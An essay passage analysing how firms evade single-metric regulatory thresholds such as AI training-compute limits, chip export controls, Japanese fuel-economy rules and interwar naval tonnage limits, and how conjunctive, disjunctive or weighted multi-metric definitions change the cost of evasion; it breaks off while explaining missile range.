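# Evading single-metric capability thresholds, and what multi-metric definitions change

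## What a threshold is and what counts as evading it

Laws and treaties often control a technology by setting a numerical threshold. Navies once agreed to limit the weight of their warships, export rules restrict missiles above a certain range, and some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The people who design ships, missiles and models know these thresholds and can stay outside the rules by keeping their designs just below them.

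In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of the chips that companies use to train AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and also passed a threshold for processing speed. Nvidia's A100 chip exchanged data at exactly 600 GB/s. A month after the restrictions, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version limited to 400 GB/s. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, quotes a company spokesperson who said the A800 met the government's "clear test". HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* relayed reports that the other main specifications had hardly changed.

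### Why rule-makers pick a number

A metric is a measurable quantity that a rule depends on, such as link speed. A threshold is the value of the metric at which the rule starts to apply, such as 600 GB/s. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, calls a threshold a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny.

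Thresholds are attractive largely because they are easy to check. Under the 2022 chip rule, an exporter uses the highest figures the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so it can check a chip without testing it. Even so, companies complained that the rule was too hard to follow. One commenter argued that complexity causes misunderstanding and non-compliance, and that simpler controls would serve the government better. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but they still simplified the calculation.

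The usual metric for AI models is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that a single A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk". Reaching that total in a week would take about 53,000 A100s running at their rated speed.

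Heim and Koessler favour training compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. The firm that rents out the computers can also check the usage without seeing the developer's code. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies and university groups. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that a law can hardly require a developer to take precautions over training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applies.

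Lawmakers worry about capability, meaning what a weapon, chip or model can do, and these numbers are proxies for it, metrics that stand in for something harder to measure. The officials who wrote the chip rule were concerned about weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. They chose link speed, according to Fortune (2023), because chips with fast links are well suited to being networked in data centres and supercomputers. Training compute is connected to risk only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error when it predicts data), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these three correlations is perfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

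Some industries set thresholds much closer to the harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They would like AI companies to define such limits, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide anything alone. Model capabilities track risk better than training compute does, but they are harder to measure, and risk itself is harder still. Rule-makers who want a number they can check therefore tend to choose one that is only loosely tied to the danger, so a designer can stay under the threshold without making the system safer.

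### Evasion, cheating, compliance and coincidence

Evasion means lawfully changing a design or activity so that it falls outside a rule while keeping much of the capability the rule targeted. Cheating means breaking the rule and hiding it, for example by smuggling or false reporting. Nvidia did not hide the A800, and a Chinese distributor published its specifications. Selling A100s under a false label would have been cheating. The rule also covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed link speed, so a full-speed chip with a software cap that the buyer could lift would still have needed a licence. This is presumably why Nvidia's spokesperson added that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

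Evasion and cheating call for different remedies, but writers on AI policy sometimes treat them as the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. It lists inaccurate figures and undisclosed training runs among the possible problems, alongside techniques such as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains ability with less compute. A perfect meter on every data centre would expose the false figures and the hidden runs but would not address distillation, because a developer who uses it can report the compute accurately.

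Sometimes an outsider cannot tell which of the two has happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them may lead to "widespread null compliance". A company that stays silent may have redesigned its product, be lying, or be outside the rule. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe another awkward case, in which a developer trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to produce a smaller model for sale below the threshold. Concealing the large model is cheating if the law covers unreleased models, but the developer has evaded the law if it covers only models on the market.

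Real compliance can look much like evasion on paper, because both bring the metric below the threshold, but compliance also lowers the model's capability. Heim and Koessler argue that this is what normally happens with training compute. For a given model architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a less capable model, so a developer who trains a smaller model to avoid the law has roughly served its purpose. They conclude that the metric is difficult to circumvent. Pistillo and Villalobos, by contrast, collect techniques that cut training compute while preserving capability or even raising it. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Heim and Koessler hold the training method fixed, while Pistillo and Villalobos let the developer change it. The first assumption better fits a developer with a deadline and an established method, and the second better fits a well-staffed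 laboratory with a reason to look for savings. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the size of those savings is uncertain, because their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

Developers also make changes for other reasons that happen to keep a model below the threshold. Better algorithms let them reach a given level of capability with less compute every year, which they want because it saves money. Heim and Koessler class this as "natural progress rather than active circumvention". A capable model escapes the threshold either way, but the distinction matters for the remedy. A clause that forbids deliberate circumvention does not cover savings that developers would have made without the law. Lowering the threshold can bring these models back into scope, and the AI Act lets the European Commission amend its figure as algorithms improve.

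### Four routes under the line

Designers who do mean to evade have a handful of ways to go about it.

The most straightforward way to evade a threshold is to lower the measured quantity and rely on other features to preserve the capability. The A800 is an example. The chip rule scored processing speed by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. If the A800's processing was as little changed as the reports suggested, it still scored above 4,800 and fell outside the rule only because of its link speed.

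A developer can also exploit the way the rule counts compute. Language models are usually trained in two stages: a long pre-training run on a huge body of text, then fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The former US Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but Pistillo and Villalobos point out that it left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could therefore have stopped pre-training short of the threshold and continued training the model under the name of fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, which keeps the count simple but leaves a known gap. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and objected that measuring each round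 would be a heavy burden because many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

Splitting means dividing one activity into pieces that each stay below the threshold. For example, a developer might use 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model, later enlarge it by adding untrained parts, and use another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train the result. Each stage is under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but the total is over it. The executive order left it unclear whether the two stages had to be added together. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" computation, so the total would probably count under that law.

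Some laws in other fields already prohibit evading thresholds. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) places special duties on the largest online platforms, called gatekeepers, and identifies them partly by quantitative thresholds. The clause reprinted in Prighter's *Article 13 Anti-circumvention* forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get under those thresholds, and lets the Commission designate the company as a gatekeeper even if it has done so. A clause like this turns splitting from evasion into cheating by making it unlawful.

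The remaining way to evade a threshold is to achieve the same result by a means the rule does not count. Distillation is an example when the law ignores the compute used to train the older model. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less training compute to match conventionally trained ones.

### What survives the change, and at what price

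Whether a design that falls below a threshold shows that the threshold failed depends on how much of the capability of concern remains after the change, and how much performance, money and time the designer gives up to make it.

The A800 gets a mixed result on that test. A customer who ran a few chips would have noticed little difference. But Wayne Lam, an analyst whom Lee interviewed, considered the slower links a clear downgrade for a data centre with thousands of chips working together, and the rule was aimed at data centres of that size. So the redesign was partly evasion and partly compliance. Nvidia had good reason to accept the loss, because about $400 million of sales in a single quarter was at risk. US officials were evidently not satisfied with the limits on the capability that remained. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its summary of the October 2023 revision that it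 removed link speed from the definition after analysing the earlier rule's effect on national security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that parameter.

Evasion can also be expensive enough to deter developers without any change in the law. A developer can train a smaller model and have it use far more compute on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute per answer cuts training compute by a factor of about 100. This preserves most of the capability, but the developer pays for the extra compute on every request, which they concede may make the route uneconomic. Distillation has no such running cost, so it is the more worrying of the two for a regulator, though it needs a capable model to learn from.

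### Thresholds that trigger scrutiny and thresholds that ban

How much evasion a rule can tolerate depends on what happens to those who cross the threshold. Under the 2022 chip rule, an exporter above the threshold could apply for a licence, but officials reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", so the threshold worked almost as a ban. The lightest rules only require a developer to register a model or send in a report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for that purpose. It accepts that they can be poor proxies for risk, but argues that a registration duty does little harm if it catches some harmless models. It calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a government uses such thresholds to restrict what developers may deploy. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that cruder proxies should trigger lighter and more provisional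 duties. They would use training compute as an initial filter, then choose safety measures based on tests of the model itself.

Evasion is less of a problem when a threshold triggers only a reporting requirement, because few developers will accept a worse product to avoid filling in a form. The regulator can also set the number low, since covering too many products does little harm, and a designer then has to give up much more capability to get below it. A ban blocks the whole sale, so a low number would stop a great deal of harmless trade. A government can use both kinds of threshold together. The 2023 chip rule restricted some chips and required exporters to notify the government about certain others.

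*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds for a worldwide pause on AI development, which would make the threshold a prohibition rather than a filter. The paper acknowledges that compute is an indirect proxy and that better algorithms will make the threshold less effective over time, so it recommends that regulators be able to revise the number quickly. It argues against using tests of the models themselves as the main threshold because they cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose. That objection is fair, but a prohibition also creates the strongest incentive to evade a metric that the paper itself expects to weaken.

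The lighter rules can tolerate only so much evasion too. A filter is meant to show the regulator which models deserve a closer look, and a model kept below the threshold may never get one. A product redesigned to avoid a ban tends to appear on the market, as the A800 did on the websites of Chinese server makers, but a model that nobody had to report can go unnoticed for much longer.

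## How combining metrics changes the cost of evasion

When designers keep getting under a threshold, rule-makers often add a second metric. This can make evasion harder or easier, depending on how the rule combines the metrics. A conjunctive definition controls an item only if the item meets all the conditions, while a disjunctive definition controls an item that meets any one of them. A rule can also use a weighted index, which multiplies each metric by a weight and adds the results into one score.

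### The cheapest way out

Take a design x that a rule controls, and let C be the set of all designs that the rule controls. To evade the rule, the designer has to find another design, x′, outside C. The redesign takes money and time, and x′ is usually less capable than x. The evasion cost is the smallest total loss the designer can manage:

E(x, C) = the minimum, over all x′ outside C, of [redesign cost from x to x′ + capability of x − capability of x′]

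Every term in the formula must be in the same unit, such as the amount the designer would pay to avoid the loss. A designer evades the rule when this cost is lower than the value of being outside it, such as the profit on sales that a ban would block.

Suppose a rule controls every design in a set A, and a legislature adds a condition that describes another set, B. If it joins the conditions with "and", the rule controls only the designs in both sets. Every design that was uncontrolled before remains so, and some others become uncontrolled too. The designer can choose the cheapest option from this larger group, so the evasion cost may fall but cannot rise. If the legislature joins the conditions with "or", the rule controls every design in either set. This removes some of the designer's options and adds none, so the evasion cost cannot fall, but the rule also controls more harmless items.

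A conjunctive rule applies only when every condition is met, so a designer can evade it by escaping whichever condition costs least to escape. The 2022 chip rule was conjunctive, which is why Nvidia could get outside it by slowing only the links. A disjunctive rule applies when any condition is met, so the designer has to escape all of them. That costs at least as much as escaping the most expensive one. It costs the full sum if each change affects only one metric, and less if a single change lowers two metrics together.

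Exemptions reverse this logic, which makes them easy to misread. Suppose a law exempts vehicles that are below a weight limit and below a speed limit. A vehicle that exceeds either limit is controlled, so the control is disjunctive even though the exemption uses "and". If the law exempted vehicles below either limit, only those exceeding both would be controlled, and the control would be conjunctive.

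### One design under five rules

Suppose a design scores 100 on each of two metrics, and its capability is the first score plus a quarter of the second, or 125 units. Cutting one point from the first score therefore removes 1 unit of capability, and cutting one from the second removes 0.25. Redesign is otherwise free. Each rule applies only to designs above its limit, not to those exactly at it.

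| The rule controls a design if | Cheapest way out | Evasion cost | Capability left |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first metric is above 60 | cut the first to 60 | 40 | 85 |
| both metrics are above 60 | cut the second to 60 | 10 | 115 |
| either metric is above 60 | cut both to 60 | 50 | 75 |
| the two scores add up to more than 160 | cut the second to 60 | 10 | 115 |
| the first score plus a quarter of the second is above 85 | any mix of cuts | 40 | 85 |

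If the rule applies only to designs that exceed the limits on both metrics, the cost of evasion falls from 40 units to 10, and the designer keeps 92% of the capability. Stricter limits hardly help. Even if the rule-maker lowered the second limit to zero, the designer could evade the rule by giving up all 100 points on that metric at a cost of 25 units, which is still less than the 40 under the single-metric rule.

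The disjunctive rule is the hardest to evade, but it can control a weaker design while exempting a stronger one. It controls a design that scores 10 on the first metric and 70 on the second, even though that design has only 27.5 units of capability. It does not control an evader's design with both scores cut to 60, which has 75 units.

An index with equal weights is no better here than the conjunctive rule, because taking a point off the second metric lowers the score as much as taking a point off the first but removes only a quarter as much capability. The last index avoids this by weighting each metric by the capability lost per point. The design's score has to fall from 125 to 85, and each unit of that fall removes one unit of capability, whichever metric the designer cuts. Giving up all of the second metric lowers the score by only 25, so the other 15 must come from the first. This index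 is effectively a direct measurement of capability, so a designer can get under the cap only by making something less capable, which is compliance in the terms of the previous section. The harmless design, at 27.5 units, is still allowed.

Some rules fall between "all" and "any", such as firearm laws that control a weapon with at least two features from a list. Suppose we add a third metric to the example, and getting under its limit costs 20. If any one high score triggers the rule, the designer must cut all three, at a cost of 70. If two high scores are needed, the designer can cut only the second and third, for 30. If all three are needed, cutting the second alone is enough, at a cost of 10.

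For AI models, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends the disjunctive form, in which a rule applies if a model exceeds either a cost threshold or a compute threshold. Cost and compute usually rise together, but a developer can sometimes reduce one by increasing the other. A developer who faced only a compute threshold could stay under it by paying people to write more of its data, which is expensive but uses no compute. If there were only a cost threshold, the developer could generate the data by machine, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute. Having both thresholds also gives some protection against error and fraud. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know exactly how much compute they took, but an auditor can check the invoice.

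### Why evaders change one feature

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name strategic classification. In the standard example, a bank scores loan applicants, who can change some of the things it measures. Hardt and colleagues formalised this in 2016 as a game in which the rule-maker moves first and the applicants respond. The same arithmetic applies to a weapons designer, except that the designer wants a score below the threshold rather than above it.

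The basic result applies to rules that add up weighted features, when each feature has a fixed cost per unit of change. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that an applicant who responds at all to such a rule changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, and stops exactly at the threshold. In the worked example, the equal-weight index gives the first metric a ratio of 1 and the second a ratio of 4, so the designer cuts only the second. With weights of 1 and 0.25, both ratios are 1, so the designer has no reason to cut one rather than the other.

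The same paper shows how a rule-maker could compensate by lowering the cap. Suppose that escaping the equal-weight index is worth 10 units to every designer. Each unit spent on redesign lowers the score by 4 points, so a designer can profitably lower it by at most 40. A rule-maker who wants to control everything above 160 can therefore set the cap at 120, and no designer whose design starts above 160 will find it worthwhile to get under the cap. But designers must now also pay to redesign anything that starts between 120 and 160, which the rule-maker never meant to control.

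So far, every change has counted as evasion. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) separates features that only affect appearances from features that bring real improvement. A loan applicant who moves spending between credit cards looks more creditworthy without being so, while one who takes a course in managing money may become so. If the easiest feature to change is one that brings real improvement, the ordinary rule already works best without moving the line. For a control on dangerous technology, this means that an easy way to avoid the control is acceptable if it removes the danger. Many changes are partly cosmetic and partly real, as the A800's slower links were. For a single feature, Shrivastava and colleagues find that the best line is then the one for applicants who never respond, the one for applicants whose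 changes are all cosmetic, or somewhere between the two.

Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a school that offers several routes to a diploma. Each student takes the easiest, whether or not it teaches anything. A conjunctive control gives designers the same choice, because they can escape it by failing any one condition. Dropping the conditions that designers can fail without losing capability is like removing the routes that teach nothing.

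### Where the assumptions fail

The neat result for the cost-weighted index depends on three assumptions that rarely hold outside a model.

Costs are rarely linear. The first few points off a metric often cost little because the design has some slack, and later points cost more. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) works out how agents respond when costs rise with the square of the change, and finds that they can spread their effort over several features. Suppose that cutting d points costs d²/40 on the first metric and d²/160 on the second. Cutting 40 points still costs 40 and 10, so the first three rules in the table are as hard to evade as before. But a designer can now evade the cost-weighted index by taking 32 points off each metric, which lowers the score by the required 40 at a total cost of only 32, because neither cut reaches the points that cost the most. The index is now easier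 to evade than the threshold on the first metric alone.

The index also assumes that everyone agrees on what capability is. Shrivastava and colleagues assume a single set of weights that determines how likely anyone is to be qualified. But a weapon or a chip has several uses, and the mix of features that matters for one use may matter little for another. A second buyer might have the reversed values, with a point on the first metric worth 0.25 and a point on the second worth 1. This buyer could satisfy the index by taking 40 points off the first metric, and would lose only 10 units of value. The rule-maker could respond by adding a second index with the weights reversed and controlling any design that exceeds 85 on either index. Both buyers would then have to give up 40 units, for example by cutting each metric to 68. With a dozen uses, though, the rule-maker would need many indices, and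 each added index would control more harmless products.

Regulators need to know the costs to set the weights, but designers know them much better. Researchers can sometimes measure them. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), a team in Kenya built a smartphone app that imitated those lenders use to judge borrowers by their phone use. The app decided cash payments for 1,557 people based on their phone behaviour. From the responses, the researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to manipulate and built decision rules that allowed for it. A regulator of chips or missiles cannot easily run such an experiment. It deals with a handful of firms, each with a reason to exaggerate the cost of a change the regulator might demand and to keep quiet about a cheap one. The costs also change as engineers learn, so the weights may need changing a few years after the law passes.

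A disjunctive rule is hard to evade because the product must be under every limit at once, but checking the metrics at different times can make evasion easier. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (2023) models applicants who face two tests in turn and may change between them. Some applicants do better to "zig-zag", passing the first test and then changing to pass the second, even though they would now fail the first. Zig-zagging saves no effort when the boundaries of the two tests meet at a right angle or wider, as separate limits on two unrelated metrics do. It helps when satisfying one test tends to work against satisfying the other. A regulator can prevent it by measuring everything on the finished product.

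### Japan's fuel-economy rules

A second metric can also give designers something new to manipulate. The best measurements of this come from the Japanese car market, where heavier cars get easier fuel-economy targets. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) call a rule "attribute-based" if it targets one characteristic but compliance also depends on another. The usual purpose of such rules is to avoid holding products to a uniform standard that would be too hard for them to meet.

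The Japanese targets fall in steps as weight rises. Under the older of the two standards that the economists studied, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just below 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg. Manufacturers had to meet their targets on average across the cars they sold, so pushing one model over a step made the requirement easier to meet for the whole fleet. For a car slightly under a step, a manufacturer could improve the engine or add weight. This allowed more designs than a rule requiring 13 kilometres per litre at any weight, so, as before, the cost of satisfying the rule could only fall.

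Ito and Sallee used government data on all the new models sold from 2001 to 2013. They counted the models in 10 kg bands and fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the steps, to estimate how many models there would have been at each weight without the rule. There were 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted at 1,520 kg, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. When the government introduced a new standard with steps at different weights, the clusters moved to the new steps, which is hard to explain by engineering or buyers' tastes. They estimate that the rule led manufacturers to make about 10% of vehicles heavier, by 110 kg on average. The version published in 2018 has the same two figures, according to UChicago News. The true increase may be larger, because Ito and Sallee assumed that no car had moved up by more than one step.

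The extra weight also made the cars more dangerous to people outside them. The 2014 paper roughly estimates the cost of that danger. An extra 110 kg raises the chance that a car is involved in a death by about 0.02 percentage points over its lifetime. At $9.3 million per life, that comes to about $2,000 for each affected car, or $1.0 billion a year if the rule affects 10% of the 5 million cars sold annually. The annual figure is shaky because the 10% is a share of the models on offer, not of sales. Ito's 2017 *What is the Optimum Policy Design for Fuel Economy Compliance?* gives a similar figure of about 100 billion yen a year. Both estimates cover only the safety effect, not the additional fuel.

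In 2009 the government added a subsidy of about $1,000 for buyers of any individual model that met the new standard early. Ito and Sallee call this a "double-notched" policy, because a model qualified only if its fuel economy reached the stepped target for its weight. They matched 675 models sold in 2008 with their 2012 versions. Most of those that gained the subsidy ended up just above the qualifying line, and most had become both more efficient and heavier, much as the theoretical model with rising costs predicts. Kei-cars, a class of very small vehicles, were an exception. The target was almost flat in their weight range, so adding weight barely lowered it, and most of the kei-cars that qualified had become more efficient and slightly lighter.

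Taking weight into account made the rule cheaper than holding every car to the same standard. Ito and Sallee used the redesigns to estimate the cost of changing each characteristic, then simulated three policies that achieved the same average fuel saving. Distortions in weight made up about 30% of the cost of the weight-based rule. A flat standard that every car had to meet would have left weights alone but cost nearly twice as much, because some cars would have needed very large improvements and others none. The cheapest policy was a flat standard with trading, under which firms that beat the target sell credits to firms that miss it. The weight-based rule cost twice as much as this policy according to UChicago News's account of the published version, and two and a half to three times as much according to the 2014 draft.

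*Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty* is somewhat more favorable to such rules than the economists above. It finds that, when demand is uncertain, a standard that adjusts for an attribute can always do better on average than a flat emission standard. But it concludes that the best adjustment for fuel economy is probably small compared with current policy.

Trading credits makes sense for fuel, where only the total matters, but it would be a strange way to control missiles. The finding about weight is easier to apply to them. Ito and Sallee's theory predicts larger distortions where the second attribute is easier to change, and car makers can evidently adjust weight to within 10 kg. Other attributes are harder to change. Ito and Sallee cite research on the US Clean Air Act, which exempts small firms in polluted counties. Firms moved to counties where the rules did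 not apply, but the researchers found no evidence that they changed their size to qualify for the exemption. A rule-maker who wants a second metric should therefore look for one that is hard to change, and should check what happens if designers change it in the wrong direction.

### Averaging several proxies

There is still a good statistical reason to use several metrics. Each is a proxy that measures the capability of concern with some error, and if the errors are independent, averaging the metrics partly cancels them. If each metric is typically wrong by 10 points, an average of four is typically wrong by 5. Errors with a common cause do not cancel in this way, so if every metric leaves out the same part of the risk, the average does too.

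Goodhart's law, which began as a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examine when this is true in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They treat a metric as the real goal plus an error, and study how the goal changes as someone selects for ever higher values of the metric.

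Whether selecting for a higher metric keeps raising the goal depends largely on how common extreme errors are. It does if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. With independent errors and a goal whose variance is four times that of the error, each extra point on a very high metric comes with roughly 0.8 extra points of the goal. The correlation between metric and goal still fades among the top scorers, so the metric gradually stops distinguishing between them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, so an extreme score is mostly error. In one of their examples, large errors also tend to accompany low values of the goal, so pushing the metric up drives the goal towards its minimum.

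Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies might weaken the effect by reducing the variance, but they leave this for later work and note that their model contains no adversary. A designer evading a control is an adversary who searches for the largest error in the favourable direction, meaning a product that scores low but remains capable. Errors may be independent across products that engineers designed without thinking about the rule, but once the rule is public, designers all choose errors that understate capability.

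Adding a metric to an average can make evasion easier. In the worked example, the equal-weight index averages two metrics with a cap of 80, and the designer must give up 10 units of capability to evade it. Suppose the rule-maker adds a third metric to make the average more accurate. The design also scores 100 on this metric, and each point cut from it reduces capability by only 0.05 units. The designer can then bring the average down to 80 by cutting 60 points from the new metric, losing only 3 units of capability. A regulator who records the three scores separately can at least notice that 100, 100 and 40 is an odd combination, which the average doesn't show.

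## Weapons limits set by one number: warship tonnage and missile range

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited warships mainly by weight until the end of 1936, and governments have limited missiles by range since the 1980s. Both metrics are closer to the capability of concern than a chip's link speed is, because a heavier ship can carry more guns and armour and a longer-ranged missile threatens more places. A designer who gets under the limit should therefore have to give up useful capability. In practice, the loss ranged from half a ship's aircraft to nothing, depending largely on how the rule measured weight or range.

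### What a treaty ton left out

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty to stop a race in building battleships. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships. It set separate total tonnage caps for aircraft carriers, including 81,000 tons for Japan. Cruisers and smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but each navy could build as many of them as it liked.

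A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. It changes by thousands of tons as the crew fills or empties the tanks, so the negotiators had to agree on one loading condition for all ships. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, gives the definition of "standard displacement" as the weight of the ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with guns, ammunition, stores and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for the boilers).

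Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, points out that no ship was ever in this condition and describes the definition as a compromise. It compares an American treaty ship with an Italian one and says the American ship would still have been weaker, but that leaving out fuel made the two much more evenly matched. A navy that had to cross the Pacific needed far more fuel than one that stayed in the Mediterranean, and if fuel had counted towards the limit, it would have had to give up guns and armour to carry it.

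The Japanese carrier Ryūjō could hold about 2,500 tons of fuel oil, none of which counted toward its standard displacement of about 7,900 tons. Long endurance therefore added little to a ship's treaty tonnage beyond the weight of the tanks and the hull around them. All five navies knew this and had the same allowance, so a designer who took advantage of it was doing what the negotiators had agreed to.

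### A carrier too small to count

The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons designed specifically and exclusively to carry aircraft. Because a ship had to meet both conditions, a designer could avoid the definition on weight alone. A flat-decked ship of 9,900 tons full of aircraft was not a carrier under the treaty and used up none of Japan's 81,000-ton carrier allowance. By contrast, the treaty counted any new warship other than a carrier as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches, so a designer had to stay under both limits to avoid that definition.

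Japan planned Ryūjō to use the gap. According to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*, the original design was an 8,000-ton ship with 24 aircraft, but the Japanese navy then decided that 24 were too few to be effective. The designers had already left off nearly all the armour to save weight. During construction, the navy added a second hangar on top of the first, which made room for 48 aircraft, though the ship could operate only 37 at a time. The hull stayed the same size, so the ship was top-heavy.

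Ryūjō joined the fleet in May 1933 and was back in the shipyard within a year. Workers added ballast and fitted bulges along the hull to make the ship more stable. A typhoon damaged the bridge and flooded the hangar in 1935, and another refit followed. By 1936 the standard displacement had risen to about 10,400 tons, above the 10,000-ton limit that the designers had set out to stay under. Japan could therefore lawfully avoid the rule only with a carrier that had 24 aircraft and little protection, because a more useful one needed more than 10,000 tons to be safe at sea. Small carriers were attractive because Japan could have built them in addition to the 81,000 tons of carriers it was allowed.

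The 1930 London treaty removed that attraction. Article 3, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, redefined a carrier as any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". This removed the displacement condition, which designers could deliberately fail to meet. Japan had started building Ryūjō five months before the signing and completed no other carrier of that type.

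The word "exclusively" left a smaller gap, since a cruiser with a landing deck still counted as a cruiser. The negotiators foresaw this and limited such decks to 25% of a navy's permitted cruiser tonnage. They also used several criteria besides weight to exempt small warships. A ship between 600 and 2,000 tons was exempt only if it had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, and a design speed of 20 knots or less.

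### The Mogami cruisers

The London treaty also set tonnage totals for cruisers, split by gun size. Japan could have 108,400 tons of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches (155 mm) and 100,450 tons with smaller guns. Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers* explains that earlier ships had used up the first allowance, while the second still had room for 50,955 tons of new ships by the end of 1936. The naval staff decided on four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, for a total of 50,900 tons.

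The first four became the Mogami class. Each carried fifteen guns in triple turrets, at the 155 mm limit. From the start, the naval staff required that these turrets could be quickly replaced with twin turrets for 203 mm (8-inch) guns, and the navy made the change on all four ships in 1939 and 1940. By then the treaty had expired. It had classified cruisers by the guns they carried, so building a ship that could take larger guns later was lawful.

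A clause about what a ship could become would have covered this, much as the 2022 chip rule covered chips that were "programmable to have" the listed speed. The Washington treaty had such a clause for merchant ships, which banned peacetime preparations for arming them, except for strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. Neither treaty had a similar clause for cruisers.

The redesign delayed Japan's heavier guns by a few years but had almost no other drawbacks. NavWeaps rates the 155 mm gun as excellent against ships, though it fired too slowly and could not elevate far enough to be suitable against aircraft. The navy later reused the 155 mm turrets on the Yamato-class battleships.

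Japan declared 8,500 tons, but the design had reached 9,500 tons by 1931, even with a welded hull to save weight. The London treaty required each government to report a new cruiser's standard displacement to the others within a month of laying it down and again within a month of completing it. Building a 9,500-ton cruiser was legal, but four of them would have left less than 13,000 tons of the allowance, too little for the other two ships in the plan. Understating the weight was cheating, which no change to the definition of a cruiser would have prevented.

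Foreign experts suspected that the declared displacement was too low, but they did not know the true figure. When British naval intelligence passed on the declared figure in 1935, the Royal Navy's director of construction remarked that the Japanese must be either lying or using cardboard. An American identification sheet from October 1942 (Division of Naval Intelligence, 1942) describes a cruiser that, judging by its guns, appears to be a rearmed Mogami. It lists an official displacement of 8,500 tons and an estimate of 14,000, while Navypedia gives 12,000 to 12,400 for the rearmed ships.

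Naval Gazing calls the Mogami class probably the worst offender against the treaty's tonnage limit, but its designers still tried to stay close to the limit, and the hulls were too weak. Mogami's hull deformed in slight seas during trials, and a typhoon soon afterwards badly damaged two of the ships. Engineers replaced many of the welds with rivets and added large bulges. The corrected design displaced 11,200 tons, almost a third more than Japan had declared, and its top speed fell from 37 knots to 35.

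### Why a missile has no single range

A ship's weight at least has a definite value once everyone agrees what to leave out. The range of a ballistic missile depends on what it carries. The engine burns for a short time at the start of the flight, and the missile then coasts like a thrown stone, so the distance depends on its speed when the fuel runs out. That speed follows from the rocket equation:

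speed at burnout = exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight at burnout)

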